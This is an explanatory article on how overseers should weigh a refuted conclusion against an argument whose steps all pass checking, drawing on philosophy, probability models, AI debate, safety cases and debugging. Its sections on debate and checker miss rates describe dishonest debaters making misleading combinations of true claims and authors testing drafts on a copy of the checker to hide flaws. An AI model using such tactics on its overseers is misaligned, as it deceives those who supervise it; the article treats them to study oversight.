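# Should an overseer reject an argument whose conclusion fails but whose steps all check?

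## A false conclusion reached by steps that all pass

In AI oversight, mathematics and safety engineering, an overseer is the person, AI model or institution that decides whether to accept an argument. A long argument is usually too much to grasp at once, so overseers tend to check it a piece at a time. Sometimes every piece passes and the overseer still has strong evidence that the conclusion is false. Philosophers have argued for centuries over what a reasonable person should do in that position. AI researchers took up the question more recently because they hope to have people supervise systems whose reasoning is too long for anyone to follow in full.

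A schoolbook example has the same shape. Let a and b be equal numbers, neither of them zero.

1. a = b
2. a² = ab (multiply both sides by a)
3. a² − b² = ab − b² (subtract b²)
4. (a − b)(a + b) = b(a − b) (factor both sides)
5. a + b = b (divide both sides by a − b)
6. 2b = b (because a = b)
7. 2 = 1 (divide both sides by b)

A reader with rusty algebra may well pass every line, since they have made each move many times before. The error is in line 5, which divides by a − b, and that is zero because a equals b. But the reader knows that 2 is not 1, so they can tell that the proof is bad, and would be right to say so, even if they never find the error.

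A step check is an inspection of one premise or inference by itself. A global refutation is evidence that the conclusion is false, without showing where the argument went wrong. In the proof that 2 = 1, the reader has one from knowing that 2 is not 1. A located flaw is a specific premise or inference that someone has shown to be wrong, such as the division by zero in that proof.

### Why the refutation and the checks conflict

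An inference is valid if its conclusion cannot be false while its premises are true. If an argument starts from true premises and makes only valid inferences, every line is true. So if the last line is false, a premise is false or an inference is invalid. Logicians call reasoning forward from true premises modus ponens and reasoning back from a false conclusion modus tollens. *One Man's Modus Ponens*, an essay on reasoning backward, quotes the writer Gary Drescher's comparison to adding up a table of numbers by rows and then by columns. If the totals differ, at least one of the sums contains a mistake, but the mismatch doesn't show which sum or which line is wrong.

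If an argument's conclusion is refuted but all its steps pass, either the refutation or at least one of the checks is wrong. This conflict can arise because a passed check means only that someone looked for an error and found none.

This holds for deductive arguments, but most reasoning about the world is looser, and a false conclusion there doesn't always mean that a step was wrong. The philosopher John Pollock, in *Defeasible Reasoning*, uses the example of someone who has seen many swans, all white, and concludes that all swans are white. Then they see a black one in Australia. They have to give up the conclusion, but their earlier observations are still correct, and it was reasonable to generalise from them at the time. Pollock calls such reasoning defeasible, meaning that new information can force a person to give up the conclusion without giving up anything it rested on. An overseer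 checking an argument based on tests and samples may therefore find no mistake in it, because the conclusion is false only in a case nobody had yet observed.

### Where the error can be

The obvious place to look for the error is in a single step. If a line divides by zero or has a wrong sign, a more careful check of that line would catch it.

An argument can also go wrong in how its acceptable steps combine. In *Debate update*, Elizabeth Barnes and Christiano describe experiments in which people debated physics questions before human judges. Dishonest debaters could make claims that were each correct but misleading in combination. They could also use a word loosely at first and settle its meaning later, to suit whichever part of the argument was under discussion. To counter misleading combinations, the researchers added a question to each round about which answer the round's claims favoured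 when taken together. Debaters could then dispute how the claims combined, as they would any other step.

Well-supported conclusions can combine into a false one without any trickery. Pollock discusses an example, the lottery paradox, which he credits to Henry Kyburg. In a fair lottery with a million tickets, there is excellent reason to think that any given ticket will lose. Together, those million conclusions imply that no ticket will win, but one must. A checker who passed each ticket's argument at a one-in-a-million risk of error was not careless. Pollock answers that nobody should conclude outright that a given ticket will lose, only that it very probably will.

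A third possibility is that the reasoning is sound but the conclusion misstates what it established. Line 4 of the false proof supports the true statement that either a − b is zero or a + b = b. If an author kept that condition through to the end but left it out of the summary, the argument would be sound but the summary would be false. Safety claims are prone to the same error, for instance when engineers test a system without internet access and someone then writes "safe to deploy" on the report's cover.

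Finally, the refutation may be wrong. Quanta Magazine reports that mathematicians struggled to find a certain mathematical object, arguably because an influential 1996 paper contained the claim that it could not exist. An AI system then found it. Boris Alexeev of OpenAI has formally proved a version of the new result, and mathematicians now think the 1996 paper is wrong. An overseer who trusted that paper would have rejected a correct construction.

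Strange conclusions are especially easy to mistake for false ones. The mathematician Timothy Gowers, also quoted in *One Man's Modus Ponens*, compares two arguments. The first starts from the assumption that every polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients has a rational solution. Applied to x² = 2, this implies that some whole number is both even and odd, so everyone rejects the assumption. The second starts from the assumption that every polynomial equation has some solution. Applied to x² = −1, this implies that there is a number that is neither positive, negative nor zero. Mathematicians accepted this number and called it i. Both results look absurd at first, but only the first is a contradiction.

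### Rebutting and undercutting

Pollock's terms for attacks on arguments closely fit the overseer's situation. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think a conclusion is false. An undercutting defeater is a reason to think an inference does not support its conclusion, though the conclusion may still be true.

In his example, an ornithologist named Herbert reports that not all swans are white. His report rebuts the generalisation that they are, though less firmly than a black swan would, since ornithologists can be mistaken. Then Simon, a reliable acquaintance, warns that Herbert is incompetent. This removes Herbert's report as a reason to reject the generalisation, which therefore stands again, even though Simon has offered no evidence about the colour of swans. A refutation is itself the product of an argument, and other arguments can attack it in the same ways.

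A global refutation is a rebutting defeater, while a located flaw in an inference works as an undercutting defeater. If the flaw is a false premise, the evidence against it rebuts the premise, and everything built on that premise loses its support. The difference matters most when the evidence is evenly matched, because an argument for a claim and the evidence that the claim is false count against each other. Pollock imagines two equally trusted people coming into a windowless room, one reporting rain and the other denying it. He concludes that the listener should believe neither. An undercutting defeater counts against an argument without the argument counting against it, so finding a flaw can break a tie that more counterevidence of the same quality might only prolong.

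Philosophers still dispute how undercutting works. Scott Sturgeon has argued that an undercutter weakens a belief only in combination with the person's beliefs about what that belief is based on, whereas a rebutter can weaken it without them. Casullo (2018), in *Pollock and Sturgeon on defeaters*, rejects this and defends Pollock. If Sturgeon is right, finding the broken step in an argument should lower the confidence only of overseers who think their confidence depends on that step.

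### Debate, recursive decomposition and safety cases

The problem arises in three AI oversight practices. One is debate, which *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed as a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for a person to judge directly. Two AI agents take turns making short statements in a zero-sum game, and a human judge picks the winner. The paper's central hypothesis is that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

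The prime-counting example shows how a debate can narrow a disagreement about a whole claim down to a specific flaw. Alice claims that there are a certain number of primes below some huge number. She also gives a count for the lower half of the range, which implies a count for the upper half. If her total is false, her count for at least one half must be false, and Bob names that half. Alice then splits that half, and they continue until they reach a single number, which the judge can test. The procedure depends on Bob knowing at every turn which half is wrong. He does not know this when the argument is obfuscated, meaning that its conclusion is false but neither its author nor its critic can efficiently find the flaw.

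*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes recursive decomposition, in which the system breaks a problem into simpler subproblems until a person can judge the smallest ones. The debate then explores only a limited path through the resulting tree of subproblems, so the overseer judges a few and takes the rest on trust.

Safety cases come from industries such as nuclear power and rail. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The developer breaks the main claim into smaller ones and supports each with tests or analysis, and reviewers examine them. If an accident happens after every smaller claim has passed review, it can be a global refutation of the main claim.

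### What it means to reject an argument

In all of these settings "reject" can refer to any of four decisions:

- disbelieving the conclusion
- giving the argument no credit as a reason for the conclusion
- penalising the author
- discarding the intermediate results

A good refutation is enough by itself to settle whether to believe a conclusion. In July 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5, found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a decades-old claim about when a system of polynomials can be reversed by other polynomials. Several independent mathematicians have since verified it, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*. Anyone who has a supposed proof of the conjecture now has reason to disbelieve its conclusion, though they may still not know which step is wrong.

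Whether an argument deserves credit is a separate question from whether its conclusion is true, since true theorems can have broken proofs. Drescher points out that showing a step to be invalid removes the argument as a reason to believe the conclusion but leaves the conclusion open. An overseer can also reasonably disbelieve a conclusion and still treat a careful argument for it as a reason to recheck the refutation.

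The verdict matters more in debate training because it is also the reward, so an agent that loses learns to argue differently. If a critic can win merely by insisting that there must be a mistake somewhere, training will punish honest agents whose long arguments happen to be correct. Requiring the critic to identify the mistake every time, however, will reward agents for hiding their mistakes well. A judge could in principle disbelieve a conclusion without penalising anybody, but the original game has no such outcome.

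Locating the flaw in an argument helps most in deciding which of its intermediate results to trust. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) covers a batch of mathematical papers describing results by an internal OpenAI model. A sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two dependent papers used, and OpenAI withdrew all three. Because the company knew where the error was, it could trace which papers relied on it. If it had known only that the first paper's conclusion was false, it would have had to guess which of that paper's results were still safe to build on.

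### Three positions

One view is that an overseer may reject an argument only after locating a flaw in it. John Stuart Mill came close to this when he held that someone who cannot answer the other side's reasons should suspend judgement. The philosopher Jeremy Fantl opposes the view in *The Limitations of the Open Mind* but presents it well. He cites Scott Aikin, who holds that a justified belief requires being able to address the existing case against it. Fantl also describes how maddening it is to argue with a listener who concedes that each step is plausible, accepts every answer to their doubts, and still doesn't believe the conclusion, leaving nothing to reply to. Requiring overseers to locate a flaw protects authors from those who reject an argument because they dislike where it leads. But applied strictly, the rule would have people doubt that anything moves until they had solved Zeno's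 paradoxes.

Others hold that refuting the conclusion is enough. David Hume thought that a person could reject a miracle report without working out how the falsehood arose, and G. E. Moore was more certain that he had a hand than of any premise a sceptic might use to deny it. Fantl argues that convincing arguments for false claims arise easily. Clever people have strong incentives to devise them, and contested questions often have seemingly flawless arguments on both sides, though at most one side can be right. Such an argument is therefore weak evidence for its conclusion. His example is a murderer who remembers committing the crime and learns that someone else's fingerprints are on the weapon. The murderer still knows who did it, despite being unable to explain the prints.

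Thomas Nagel reports a similar example from the philosopher Alvin Plantinga, who compares religious faith to the memory of an innocent defendant facing strong evidence of guilt. Plantinga concludes that general biological evidence need not dissuade a Christian from believing in the resurrection. This is awkward for an overseer who relies on a private refutation, because anyone can claim to have one. The overseer should therefore explain to others why theirs is reliable. Fantl argues that knowledge best survives an opposing argument when the person lacks the skill to evaluate that argument but is competent with the evidence for their own view. A human judging a much more capable AI system would often meet the first condition. Whether they meet the second depends on the refutation. Running a program and watching it crash, for example, takes far less skill than following an argument that it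 cannot crash.

The remaining position is to weigh the false conclusion against the steps that check. Fantl quotes Thomas Kelly, who thinks a reader who finds no flaw should accept the better explanation of that failure, whether it is that no flaw exists or that the reader is not good enough to see it. Fantl reasons similarly when he asks whether it would be a greater miracle for a well-supported belief to be false or for a clever person to produce a misleading argument that Fantl cannot fault. He and Kelly therefore differ little, and much of the remaining disagreement is about how often each thing happens. Nathan Ballantyne, for one, thinks people rarely have evidence strong enough to set aside opposing material they have not examined, while Fantl is more optimistic. An overseer can reject a proof that 2 = 1 without estimating any of this, but to judge a construction that contradicted a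 respected 1996 paper, an overseer would have needed some idea of how often such papers are wrong and how often checkers miss a bad step.

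## Weighing passed step checks against a refutation

Whether a refutation should outweigh a set of passed checks depends largely on how many flaws the checks miss. In a simple model, an argument has n steps, each flawed with probability e, independently of the others. A checker inspects every step. It always passes sound steps and passes a flawed step with probability m, the miss rate.

A step that passed is either sound, which has probability 1 − e, or flawed and missed, which has probability em. So the chance that a passed step is sound is (1 − e)/(1 − e + em), and the chance that all n steps are sound is

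((1 − e)/(1 − e + em))ⁿ

Suppose 1 step in 100 is flawed and the checker misses 1 flaw in 10. Each passed step is then sound with probability 0.99/0.991, or about 0.999. If every step passes, the chance that the whole argument is free of flaws is 0.98 for 20 steps but only 0.36 for 1,000. The expected number of missed flaws is roughly n × e × m, where n is the number of steps, e is the fraction that are flawed, and m is the fraction of flaws the checker misses. This is 0.02 for the short argument and 1 for the long one.

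Viteri and DeDeo (2020), in *Explosive Proofs of Mathematical Truths*, start from the same worry, which they trace to Hume. They note that a proof of more than 700 steps is more likely than not to have failed if the error rate is 1 in 1,000 per step. The error rate left in the model after checking is also about 1 in 1,000.

Real error rates are hard to find. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, collected a few while studying how far to trust calculations about catastrophic risks. Hospital staff get a drug dose wrong about 1–2% of the time, and roughly 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained errors, mostly in rounding and transcription. For a simple calculation by a careful analyst, they think 1 mistake in 1,000 is a reasonable guess. Miss rates are even less certain. A bug in a widely used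 search routine in Java's standard libraries went unnoticed for nine years. The model's numbers are therefore illustrative, and the model is more useful for showing which rates matter than for giving an exact answer.

### Adding the refutation

A flawed argument can still reach a true conclusion. If half of flawed arguments do, the conclusion of the 20-step argument is true with probability 0.98 + (0.02 × 0.5) = 0.99. For the 1,000-step argument, the probability is 0.364 + (0.636 × 0.5) = 0.682.

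Now suppose that a refutation turns up 90% of the time when a conclusion is false and 1% of the time when it is true. Take 10,000 arguments of each length, all of which passed every check:

| | 20 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| True conclusions | 9,900 | 6,820 |
| False conclusions | 100 | 3,180 |
| True conclusions that meet a refutation | 99 | 68 |
| False conclusions that meet a refutation | 90 | 2,862 |
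| Chance that a refuted conclusion is true | 99/189 ≈ 0.52 | 68/2,930 ≈ 0.02 |

The same refutation leaves the short argument's conclusion with about even odds of being true and makes the long argument's conclusion very unlikely to be true. At these rates, the refutation starts to outweigh the passed checks at 22 steps.

Ord and colleagues do the first part of this calculation for risk reports. Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe given a flawed argument, the real probability is just over one in a million, nearly all of it from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

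*One Man's Modus Ponens* quotes William Flesch's reply to an argument by the philosopher Derek Parfit. Parfit assumed that fewer than one in a billion billion possible starting conditions would have produced a universe fit for life. He thought even atheists should give God better odds than that, and so should find God a likelier explanation than chance. Flesch replied that Parfit had overlooked a far more probable possibility, that current cosmology is mistaken.

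### Changing the assumptions

The next table gives the chance that the conclusion is true after the refutation. Each row changes one of the original assumptions.

| Assumption | 20 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.52 | 0.02 |
| Flawed arguments reach true conclusions 90% of the time | 0.85 | 0.14 |
| The refutation turns up against 10% of true conclusions | 0.92 | 0.19 |
| A second checker, whose misses are independent of the first's | 0.92 | 0.18 |
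| A second checker, whose misses correlate at 0.56 with the first's | 0.65 | 0.04 |
| One checker who misses 1 flaw in 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.69 |
| An author who uses only flaws the checker misses | 0.10 | 0.01 |

Even the 1,000-step argument can hold up if the miss rate is low enough. Proof assistants, programs that check every inference mechanically, are the obvious way to achieve such a rate. The usual alternative is to add more checkers, but that works much less well if they share blind spots. Two checkers who each miss 10% of flaws will both miss only 1% if their errors are independent, but about 6% if their errors have a correlation of 0.56.

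The figure of 0.56 comes from *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), which measured how often AI models made the same mistakes when picking the better of two responses. On one benchmark, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91–93% of the time, but they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. A larger panel had ten judges, made by prompting each of five smaller models with openly available weights in two ways. Their average error correlation was about 0.21, so together they carried about as much statistical information as 3.5 independent judges. The correlation for step checks could be higher or lower, because checking a step is a different task from picking a preferred response.

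Earlier work, *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), also found that models' mistakes grow more alike as their capabilities improve, even after correcting for the agreement that accuracy alone produces. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) adds that models from the same developer share more errors. But Hossain and colleagues found that choosing frontier models from different companies hardly helped. The correlation was 0.42 between companies and 0.40 among Google's Gemini models. Pairing a frontier model with a weaker open one lowered it to 0.07. Even so, a majority vote of the three frontier models from different companies was slightly more accurate than that of a mixed panel of eleven (93.3% against 91.5%), whose weaker judges made more errors.

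Passed checks are weaker evidence when the author is trying to get an argument through. Suppose the author can test drafts on a copy of the checker, which passes 10% of flawed drafts. After 20 independent flawed drafts, the chance that at least one has passed is 88%. The author submits only a draft that passed, so the overseer sees a clean record. The checker then misses close to 100% of the flaws that reach the overseer, and passing means very little. A short argument is also no longer much safer than a long one, because the author needs only one well-hidden flaw.

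A clean record can be suspicious even when the author is honest. At the original rates, 1,000 steps should contain about ten flaws, and the checker should catch nine. The chance that every step passes the first time is about 1 in 8,400, so an overseer who sees this should suspect that the author is far more careful than assumed, or that the checker misses far more flaws. If the checker instead flagged some steps and the author repaired them properly, the original estimate of 0.36 barely changes.

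The refutation can also share a source with the argument. Suppose both the 20-step argument and its refutation use a data set that has a 5% chance of being corrupt, and the checkers can't tell whether it is. If it is corrupt, the conclusion is as likely to be false as true, and the refutation turns up half the time whether the conclusion is true or false. After the refutation, the conclusion has a probability of 0.51, almost the same as before, but the chance that the data set is corrupt has risen from 5% to 58%. The overseer should therefore check the data set before rereading the steps or repeating the refutation.

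Finally, the model treats every argument as a chain. Long chains are usually fragile, meaning that an error in one or a few steps can overturn them. Viteri and DeDeo show that at an error rate of 1 in 1,000, a chain of 1,000 steps fails 63% of the time, but two independent lines of 500 steps, either of which would be enough, both fail only 15% of the time. They analysed 48 proofs written with the proof assistant Coq and four human works, and found many alternative routes. In their simulation, a 1% error rate per step still left average belief in most of the final theorems above 99%. The lowest average was 90.6%, for Spinoza's *Ethics*. But the simulation models how people come to believe proofs, and Viteri and DeDeo say it can model belief in false claims equally well. So it doesn't show that this confidence is justified, particularly where the routes share a mistake.

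### How sure the overseer has to be

A probability does not by itself tell an overseer what to do. Let B be the benefit of accepting a true conclusion and H the harm of accepting a false one, and count rejection as zero. If the conclusion is true with probability p, accepting it is worth pB − (1 − p)H on average. That is positive when

p > H/(B + H)

If harm and benefit are equal, the threshold is 0.5, and the 20-step argument narrowly passes with 0.52 after the refutation. If the harm is even 15% larger than the benefit, the argument falls short. If the harm is 1,000 times the benefit, the threshold is 0.999, and the argument falls short even before the refutation, since 20 passed checks brought it only to 0.99. An overseer deciding whether to deploy a dangerous system might well be in that position. The 1,000-step argument, even after being refuted, is worth acting on if the benefit is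 more than about 42 times the harm. For example, a mathematician might reasonably spend an afternoon on an idea with a 2% chance of being right.

Ord and colleagues make a similar point about stakes. They write that an extra one-in-a-million chance of a billion deaths deserves investigation, while the same extra chance of a house fire does not.

The overseer can often gather more evidence before deciding. With harm and benefit equal, accepting the refuted 20-step argument is worth only about 0.05B on average. A conclusive inspection would raise this to 0.52B, so the inspection is worth nearly half of B. For the refuted 1,000-step argument, the same inspection is worth about 0.02B. For this decision alone, looking for the flaw is most valuable when the evidence is close to the threshold, but it can be worth more if other work depends on the intermediate results.

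### Rejecting the whole and trusting each part

Passing every step and then rejecting the argument may seem inconsistent. In 1965 the philosopher David Makinson described a version of this puzzle, now called the preface paradox. An author has good reason to believe each statement in a long book, but has written many such books and later found errors in all of them. So the author writes in the preface that this one must contain an error too. Each statement seems justified, and so does the preface, but they can't all be true.

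Probabilities resolve most of this puzzle. If each of 1,000 independent statements has a 99.9% chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is 37%, so the author can be very confident of every statement and still expect an error somewhere. As with the lottery tickets, the puzzle remains for anyone who thinks a person should fully believe each statement and also everything that follows from them together.

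The overseer's position differs from the author's in one respect, because the refutation is evidence about this argument's conclusion and not just about the author's record. After the refutation, the 1,000-step argument is 98.8% likely to contain a flaw, but the chance that any particular step is flawed rises only from 0.10% to 0.16%. In the 20-step argument, it rises from 0.10% to 2.4%. An overseer can therefore be almost certain that a long argument is flawed, with little reason to doubt any one step, and would still be right to reject it.

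### Which premise to blame

The French physicist Pierre Duhem, in *Physical Theory and Experiment*, argued that a failed prediction never refutes a single hypothesis in isolation. Newton's theory of light as tiny projectiles implied that light travels faster in water than in air, but Léon Foucault found that it travels more slowly. According to Duhem, this showed that something in Newton's system was wrong, but not necessarily the projectile hypothesis. Newton had also made assumptions about how matter attracts and repels the projectiles, and physicists who cared enough could probably have changed those assumptions and kept the projectiles.

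Duhem thinks a physicist is like a doctor, who can't dissect the patient and has to infer the cause from the symptoms, rather than a watchmaker, who can take a stopped watch apart and examine each wheel. An overseer with a written argument is better off than the physicist, since the overseer can inspect each step separately. But the refutation also rests on assumptions. When Otto Wiener ran an experiment to refute a claim about polarised light, Henri Poincaré pointed out that physicists could keep the claim if they gave up a standard assumption about how to measure the light's intensity. Duhem concludes that anyone who blames one proposition is vouching for all the others, and can be only as sure of the verdict as of the others. He leaves it to "good sense" to decide which proposition to give up, and admits that good sense is vague and can take a long time to settle a dispute.

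Dorling (1982), in *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem*, tries to replace good sense with arithmetic. In the nineteenth century, astronomers found that the moon was speeding up in a way that Newton's theory of gravity did not predict if effects such as tidal friction were too small to disturb the earth's rotation noticeably. Dorling imagines a scientist who was 60% sure of Newton's theory and 90% sure of the assumption about rotation. Dorling estimates that only 2% of the rival theories, weighted by how plausible they seemed, could explain the speeding-up while keeping that assumption.

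| | Before | Share that fits the observation | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newton right, rotation undisturbed | 0.54 | none | 0 |
| Newton right, rotation disturbed | 0.06 | all | 0.56 |
| Newton wrong, rotation undisturbed | 0.36 | 2% | 0.07 |
| Newton wrong, rotation disturbed | 0.04 | all | 0.37 |

The last column is the product of the first two, rescaled to add up to 1. Confidence in Newton's theory falls only from 0.60 to 0.56, while confidence in the rotation assumption, which had seemed safer, falls from 0.90 to 0.07. Dropping that assumption explains the observation, whereas replacing Newton's theory usually doesn't. An overseer should therefore ask which step's failure would explain the refutation, not just which step looked weakest beforehand.

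In *Duhem's Problem, the Bayesian Way, and Error Statistics*, put online in 2022, Deborah Mayo argues that reconstructing scientists' beliefs in this way doesn't show which hypothesis they ought to blame. She says scientists often find out by testing an auxiliary assumption separately from the main hypothesis. This is good advice for an overseer who can run such a test. Dorling's calculation needs an estimate of how well the alternatives explain the evidence, and an overseer may have little basis for one when the argument is new and its author is cleverer than they are.

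### Moore's argument and the charge of dogmatism

Moore rejected the sceptic's premises because he was surer that he had a hand, which is good reasoning if the sceptic's argument is valid. The probability that all the premises are true can't exceed the probability of the least likely one. So if the overseer is surer that the conclusion is false than that the least likely premise is true, the overseer has to reject the premises as a group.

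But the rule is stricter than it needs to be. In the 1,000-step argument, each step has a 99.9% chance of being sound, and few refutations are that reliable. An overseer who compared the refutation with one step at a time would find each step more certain than the refutation and might accept a false conclusion. The overseer should instead compare the refutation with all the steps together. The rule also doesn't identify which premise to drop, as Dorling's example shows.

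Thomas Kelly, in "Moorean Facts and Belief Revision" (2005), defends the related rule of keeping a judgement about a particular case when a general principle conflicts with it. *Why Philosophy Can Overturn Common Sense* opposes both that rule and Moore's idea that common sense is more plausible than philosophical claims. Pickavance (2011), in *Skeptics Can Win (But Almost Never Will)*, also argues that Kelly's critique of scepticism fails. An overseer is usually better placed than any of these philosophers, because someone can at least try to measure how often tests and calculations raise false alarms, whereas there is no obvious way to measure how often common sense is wrong about whether we have hands.

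The usual objection to Moore is that his move licenses dogmatism, since anyone sure enough of a belief can dismiss every argument against it. Saul Kripke turned this into a paradox. If a person knows that something is true, any evidence against it must be misleading, so it seems they should resolve to ignore all such evidence in future. Gilbert Harman replied that new evidence can make the person stop knowing the claim, in which case they are no longer entitled to call the evidence misleading.

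Even very good judges can wrongly reject an argument because of what it implies. In an interview quoted in *One Man's Modus Ponens*, the philosopher Alex Rosenberg recalls that Einstein objected to quantum mechanics in the 1930s because it implied "spooky action at a distance". Decades later, experiments showed that the implication was correct.

In the model, a dogmatist sets the refutation's false-alarm rate at zero. No number of passed checks can then outweigh the refutation, however short the argument. An overseer who admits a false-alarm rate of 1% has to favor the argument over the refutation when the checks are good enough. In the table of changed assumptions, the 1,000-step argument outweighs the same refutation once the miss rate falls to 1 in 1,000.

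A subtler kind of dogmatism is to keep looking for refutations of unwelcome conclusions and stop at the first success. Suppose an overseer makes 50 independent attempts, each with a 1% chance of seeming to refute a true conclusion. The chance that at least one does so is about 40%. If the overseer reports only that a refutation was found, that report is about 2.5 times as likely when the conclusion is false as when it is true, compared with 90 times for a single attempt. The 20-step argument's conclusion would then still have a probability of about 0.975. Overseers who reject an argument because of a refutation should therefore say how many others they tried, just as authors should say how many drafts they submitted to the checker.

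## Counterexamples and how to trace them through an argument

A counterexample is a concrete case in which a general claim is false. If someone claims that a program sorts every list correctly, one list that comes out in the wrong order refutes the claim. Anyone can confirm this by running the program, without reading the code or the argument that it works. Showing that a program is correct takes more than one case. In a quiz about search routines in Communications of the ACM, the programs in the early questions were wrong, and one failing case was enough to answer each question. The next question was about a version that might be right, and it asked readers for an argument.

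A counterexample is usually the strongest global refutation an overseer can have, because one the overseer has run and checked is almost never a false alarm. It is also just as strong if it took a long search to find. For example, a badly sorted list refutes the claim that a program sorts correctly, whether it was the first list the critic tried or the millionth.

A concrete case can also help find the flaw. Substituting a = b = 1 into the schoolbook proof that 2 = 1 turns the first four lines into 1 = 1, 1 = 1, 0 = 0 and 0 = 0, and the fifth into 2 = 1. Even a reader who sees nothing wrong with dividing by a − b can then tell from the arithmetic alone that the error occurred between lines 4 and 5.

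### Counterexamples to the theorem and to a lemma

The philosopher Imre Lakatos (1963), in *Proofs and Refutations (I)*, sorted counterexamples by what they refute. He wrote the work as a classroom dialogue about Euler's formula for polyhedra, which are solids with flat faces such as cubes and pyramids. If V is the number of corners, E the number of edges and F the number of faces, the formula is V − E + F = 2. A cube has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. The teacher offers a proof, due to the French mathematician Augustin-Louis Cauchy, that the formula holds for every polyhedron:

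1. Imagine that the surface is made of rubber. Cut out one face and stretch the rest flat. The flat network has one face fewer, so it remains to show that V − E + F = 1 for the network.
2. Draw diagonals until every face is a triangle. Each diagonal adds one edge and one face, so the total doesn't change.
3. Take the triangles away one at a time. Each removal takes away either one edge and one face, or two edges, one corner and one face, so the total still doesn't change. The last triangle has 3 corners, 3 edges and 1 face, and 3 − 3 + 1 = 1.

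A pupil objects to step 3. Taking a triangle out of the middle of the network removes a face but no edges or corners, so the total changes. Lakatos calls this a local counterexample because it refutes a lemma, one of the proof's intermediate claims. A global counterexample would refute the theorem itself, but this network came from a cube, and the formula is true of cubes. The proof needs repair, though nobody has a reason to doubt the conclusion. The teacher first tries removing only triangles at the boundary, which also fails, and ends up claiming only that some suitable order of removal exists.

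Another pupil describes a cube with a smaller cube-shaped hollow inside it. This solid has 16 corners, 24 edges and 12 faces, so V − E + F = 4 and the theorem is false. The hollow cube also refutes step 1, because nobody can stretch its surface flat after removing one face. It is therefore both a global and a local counterexample, and the proof's author knows which step to restrict. According to Lakatos, the mathematician Simon Lhuilier thought of this example after seeing crystals enclosed in other crystals in a friend's mineral collection.

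The hardest case in the dialogue is a cylinder. It has no corners, two circular edges and three faces, so V − E + F is 1 rather than 2. Yet it passes the steps as the class had written them. After removing the bottom, one can flatten the rest. The cylinder has no corners to draw diagonals between, so it is no exception to the claim that every diagonal cuts a face in two. It is a global counterexample but not a local one, because it contradicts the conclusion without contradicting any stated step.

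The overseer faces the same kind of problem, and Lakatos's answer is to look for an unstated assumption. The philosopher Gregory Currie restates the rule this way: if a counterexample refutes the conclusion but none of the stated premises, those premises don't establish the conclusion, and the argument is missing a hidden lemma that the counterexample also refutes. For the cylinder, one hidden lemma is that the flattened surface stays in one piece whichever face is removed. Another is that every face with more than three sides, or with a curved edge, has diagonals that cut it into triangles. When a pupil protests that everyone had taken these lemmas for granted, a classmate replies that nobody had imagined they could be false until the cylinder came up.

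An author can abuse this method by adding any condition that excludes the counterexample. One of Lakatos's pupils points out that the lemma "all polyhedra have at least 17 edges" would exclude the cylinder. But no part of the proof uses this lemma, and it would also exclude the cube, which obeys the formula. An overseer who receives a repaired argument should ask where the reasoning uses the new condition.

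### Searching a chain of claims

When an argument consists of a few general lemmas, the overseer can test each one on the counterexample. For a long argument, a binary search is quicker. Suppose the argument is a chain of 1,000 steps, in which each claim is meant to follow from the one before, and that for the counterexample the first claim is true and the last is false. The overseer tests the claim in the middle. If it is true, there must be a bad step after it, and if it is false, there must be one before it. The half with the bad step also starts with a true claim and ends with a false one, so the overseer can repeat the test on that half. Because 2¹⁰ is 1,024, ten tests are enough to find a true claim followed immediately by a false one, and the inference between those two claims is invalid.

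This works even if the chain switches between true and false several times, because the remaining stretch always contains at least one bad step. But the search finds only one bad step, so the overseer should run it again after the author makes a repair.

Programmers use the same method to find the change that broke a piece of software. The user gives Git, a version-tracking program, one version that worked and one that doesn't, and Git picks a version midway between them to test. With 675 versions left, it estimates that the search will take roughly 10 more steps.

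### Searching a tree of claims

Most long arguments are structured roughly like trees, with each claim resting on several smaller ones. An overseer can start at the false conclusion and test the claims directly beneath it. If one is false, the overseer moves down to it and repeats the test. When the overseer reaches a false claim whose supporting claims are all true, the step from those claims to the false one is invalid. If each claim rests on ten others and the tree is three levels deep, it has 1,000 claims at the bottom, but the search needs at most 30 tests.

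Computer scientists call this algorithmic debugging. Insa and Silva (2011), in *Optimal Divide and Query (extended version)*, illustrate it with a faulty program that sorts the list [1, 3] into [3, 1]. The program works by sorting everything after the first item and then inserting the first item in its place. The debugger asks the programmer four questions:

1. Is [3, 1] the right result of sorting [1, 3]? No.
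2. Is [3] the right result of sorting [3]? Yes.
3. Is [3, 1] the right result of inserting 1 into [3]? No.
4. Is [1] the right result of inserting 1 into an empty list? Yes.

Inserting 1 into [3] went wrong, although the smaller insertion beneath it was right, so the bug must be in the rule for inserting an item into a non-empty list. That rule does compare the two numbers the wrong way round. The programmer can locate the bug without looking at the code, as long as they know what a correctly sorted list looks like.

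The number of questions depends on their order. A strategy called divide and query picks a claim with about half of the remaining tree beneath it. Insa and Silva tested their version on several programs, the largest of which performed 4,619 calculations. When they assumed each calculation in that program in turn to be the faulty one, their version needed about 12 questions on average, compared with about 21 for working down from the top and about 2,300 for going through the calculations one at a time. Their method also lets the programmer give more weight to calculations that are more likely to be wrong, so an overseer with some idea of which steps are risky can ask fewer questions.

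### What tracing requires

In all of these searches, the overseer must judge intermediate claims without relying on the argument for them. This is easy when the claims are about short lists of numbers. But in a long argument by a capable AI system, an intermediate claim may be as hard to judge as the conclusion and, unlike the conclusion, may have no convenient test.

Even occasional wrong judgements can make the search fail, because a single one sends it into the wrong half. If the chain contains one bad step and each judgement is independently right 90% of the time, ten judgements are all right only 35% of the time. Taking the majority of three independent judgements at each point raises this to about 75%, but requires three times as many judgements.

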